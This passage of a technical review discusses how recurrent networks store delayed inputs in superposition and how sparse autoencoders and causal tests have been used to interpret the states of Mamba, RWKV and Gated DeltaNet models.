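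### Smooth and sharp forgetting

With a linear recurrence, old inputs fade but never disappear. In both example networks, an input ten steps old still has a projection of about 0.06. Sharma and colleagues call this smooth forgetting. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) had already derived how accurately items can be recalled from random recurrent networks with shrinking weights, where recall is better for recent items than for old ones.

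A ReLU inside the recurrence allows sharp forgetting. If the recurrent weights send an expired input to (−1, −3), the next ReLU sets both numbers to zero and erases the input. Nonlinear networks trained on sparse inputs learned to do this. They also packed all the waiting inputs into the region that doesn't affect the readout and left only w_k outside it. The waiting directions often lay together in the quadrant where both units are positive, because the recurrent ReLU leaves activity there unchanged.

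Both descriptions assume one nonzero input at a time. If the state also holds another item, say (4, 4), adding the expired item (−1, −3) gives (3, 1). Both coordinates are positive, so the ReLU erases nothing and the surviving item is distorted. In a nonlinear network, the directions w_s are well defined only in the limit of very sparse inputs.

### Features are kept for the whole delay or not at all

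A network may also have more features than dimensions at each step, which Sharma and colleagues call spatial superposition. They gave two-unit nonlinear networks five inputs, A to E, and weighted errors on A most heavily and errors on E least.

| Delay k | Features kept | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 6 |
| 2 | A, B | 6 |
| 3 | A | 4 |
| 5 | A | 6 |

At k = 0 the network has nothing to remember, and its five directions form a regular pentagon, as in the feed-forward networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*. As the delay grows, the network drops whole features, starting with the least important. It never keeps a feature for only part of the delay, because a value that disappears even one step before it is due doesn't reduce the error. At k = 3, keeping B as well as A would take eight directions, and these networks apparently could not fit more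 than about six into the plane.

This should make slots somewhat easier to find. A feature that such a network stores should be readable at every age up to k, and a feature missing at one age is probably missing altogether. But the rule comes from a task with one fixed deadline. If a task rewarded recalling an item early, the network might keep that item for a shorter time.

### From two units to a hundred

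Most of these results, including the spirals, the change from 90° to 270°, the stages of learning and the five-feature comparison, come from networks with two units. The loss formula extends to larger networks and to inputs with several entries, and the eigenvalue proof holds for hidden states of any size.

Sharma and colleagues checked the main prediction in larger nonlinear networks on the 2-delay task. With ten inputs and 2, 5 or 10 units, the networks produced positive outputs only for the right input at the right age. Networks with more units handled more of the inputs. The researchers also trained networks with 100 units and 75 inputs, which would need 225 directions to store everything. The best-performing ones again kept their largest waiting directions in the region that the readout ignores. This test uses average projections onto the readout, so it supports the idea of a free region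 but gives little evidence of how the directions are arranged inside it.

The theory also covers only independent inputs that the network has to repeat. Sharma and colleagues leave tasks that combine stored inputs to future work, and they acknowledge that sparsity in time may be a strong assumption.

### Recovering more directions than dimensions

In the delay task, a researcher can calculate every w_s from the weights. In a language model, nobody knows the list of features in advance. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activity vectors from a few directions chosen out of a large dictionary. For an activity vector x, it computes

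fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The vectors dᵢ are the dictionary, and F is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. Training makes x̂ close to x and penalizes the sum of the fᵢ, so that most fᵢ are zero for any given x.

When two combinations of directions reconstruct a state equally well, the one with the smaller sum of coefficients has the lower penalty. Suppose the dictionary contains the unit-length versions of the three directions from the start of this section, (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The state (1, 1) is 1.41 times the middle direction, or 1 times each of the outer two added together. The coefficients sum to 1.41 in the first case and 2 in the second, so training favors using the middle direction alone. In the 45° network, this means interpreting the state as one input from one step ago, which is more likely to be right if inputs are sparse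 but is wrong if two inputs arrived.

A dictionary can also miss how its directions are related. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that treating features as independent directions discards their geometry. In the delay task, for example, the directions w₀ to w_k represent one input at successive ages and are linked by W_h. A sparse autoencoder that found them all would return k + 1 separate features without the links between them.

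### Layer outputs in Mamba and RWKV

Mamba and RWKV are families of language models that process text recurrently, with a state of fixed size. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and on Pythia, a transformer of similar size. Both models have 768 dimensions, and each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 24,576 directions.

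They analysed the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes to the next. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector. This vector can contain information that the layer has just read from its recurrent state, but it isn't the recurrent state itself, which carries information to the next token.

For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues looked for the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated with it most strongly. The average best correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Matching neurons instead of features produced almost no similarity. Results for an RWKV model were similar but slightly lower.

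They measured readability by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate how consistent each feature's ten strongest activations were. Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 were mostly unreadable, and the best-matched features were usually simple, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. The average of 0.74 therefore partly reflects how many simple features the two models share.

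Wang and colleagues also ran a causal test on the recurrent state, without using the dictionary. When a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, a language model tends to predict B. They replaced the state just before the second A with one from a text in which something other than B had followed A. This lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 units at layer 17 and had very little effect at most other layers. The effect was about as large when the two As were 128 tokens apart as when they were 8 apart. Mamba writes B into this state one token late, because a short filter first combines neighbouring tokens.

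In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also trained an autoencoder on Mamba, but it compresses 768 numbers to 230, so it can't separate features that outnumber the dimensions. They describe it as a low-dimensional summary. As causal evidence, they multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5, which improved benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models. For Mamba, the procedure selected 668 of 768 candidates, so the result is weak evidence of what any one of them represents.

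### Analysing the state itself

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) uses a second Mamba model to reconstruct a text from the first one's recurrent state, then compares the types of words that are recovered. This measures what the first model forgets but doesn't identify directions in its state, because the decoder is a full language model and can extract information stored in almost any arrangement.

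*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) comes closer to a readable set of directions. Its models learn to store key-value pairs of tokens and return the value when given the key. Their compressed state has no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary gives a much larger table, with a row and a column for every token, that approximately shows which value goes with which key. The vocabulary is used in place of a basis, with more directions than the state has dimensions. This is easier because tokens are the only thing worth storing in this task, which is not true of ordinary text.

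The most direct use of sparse autoencoders on a recurrent state is by Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*. In models such as Gated DeltaNet, the state is a matrix S, and each token adds a key vector times a value vector:

S(t) = α(I − βkkᵀ) S(t−1) + βkvᵀ

The forget gate α shrinks the old contents, and the term with kkᵀ removes what was stored under the same key. Each entry in Young's dictionary, called an atom, is a product of two vectors, as a write is, so an atom can take the place of a single write.

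In the causal test, Young removes the model's own write at a token where an atom is active, inserts the atom at its measured strength, and lets the model continue. Young then compares the final predictions with those of the unedited model. In a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, inserting the atom disturbed the predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. A random atom usually disturbed them more than deletion did.

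Doing less damage than deletion is a weak test, however. By median disturbance, inserting the atom avoided 63% of the damage from deletion in layer 9, but only 27% in layer 1 and 29% in layer 17. The success rate was 88.1% on a Mamba-2 model, but 48% on a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters and 45% on an RWKV-7 model, no better than chance. The larger Qwen model's autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than the smaller one's, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee directions that the model can use.

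Young gives less evidence that the atoms are readable. The paper describes a few atoms by the text that activates them, such as one for the punctuation next to numbers in a list and another for pieces of newly introduced names. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed closely reproduced fewer than 1% of the atoms. The linear networks studied earliest had infinitely many equivalent bases, and these dictionaries seem to have a similar problem, even though sparsity was supposed to select a single basis.

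The dictionary also has fewer atoms than the state has dimensions. The state of one attention-like head has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, while the dictionary has 2,048 atoms, only 316 of which were ever active on the validation texts. *WriteSAE* therefore tests whether learned atoms can replace writes, but not whether the state holds more features than it has dimensions.

### Do features separate by age?

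In the delay task, an input has a different direction at each age. Young's analysis of Gated DeltaNet implies that a write instead keeps its direction and shrinks if it has little overlap with later keys, because each step then only multiplies it by the forget gate. After three steps with gates of 0.9, it has 73% of its original size.

Young uses this to predict how a small addition to the state will affect a later output. The formula multiplies together the accumulated forget gates, the atom's match with the current query, and its match with the output word. For eight atoms in the smaller Qwen model, it accounted for about 98% of the variance in the measured effects. It failed on Mamba-2 and on the larger Qwen model, where a constant guess would have done slightly better.

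If the formula is right for the smaller model, a dictionary has to use the same atom for a recent name and for that name fifty tokens later, when the atom would be active at a lower strength. A weak activation could then mean either an old write or a recent write that was weak from the start. Models of this kind retrieve items by key, so they may have little need to record age in the state.

None of these studies appears to have tested this directly. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report the closest measurement, a correlation of 0.65 between features and token position. But position is counted from the start of the text, so a feature can track it without recording how long ago any particular input arrived. A direct test would present the same key and value, vary the number of unrelated tokens that follow, and check whether the same dictionary features stay active in the state or different ones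 replace them.
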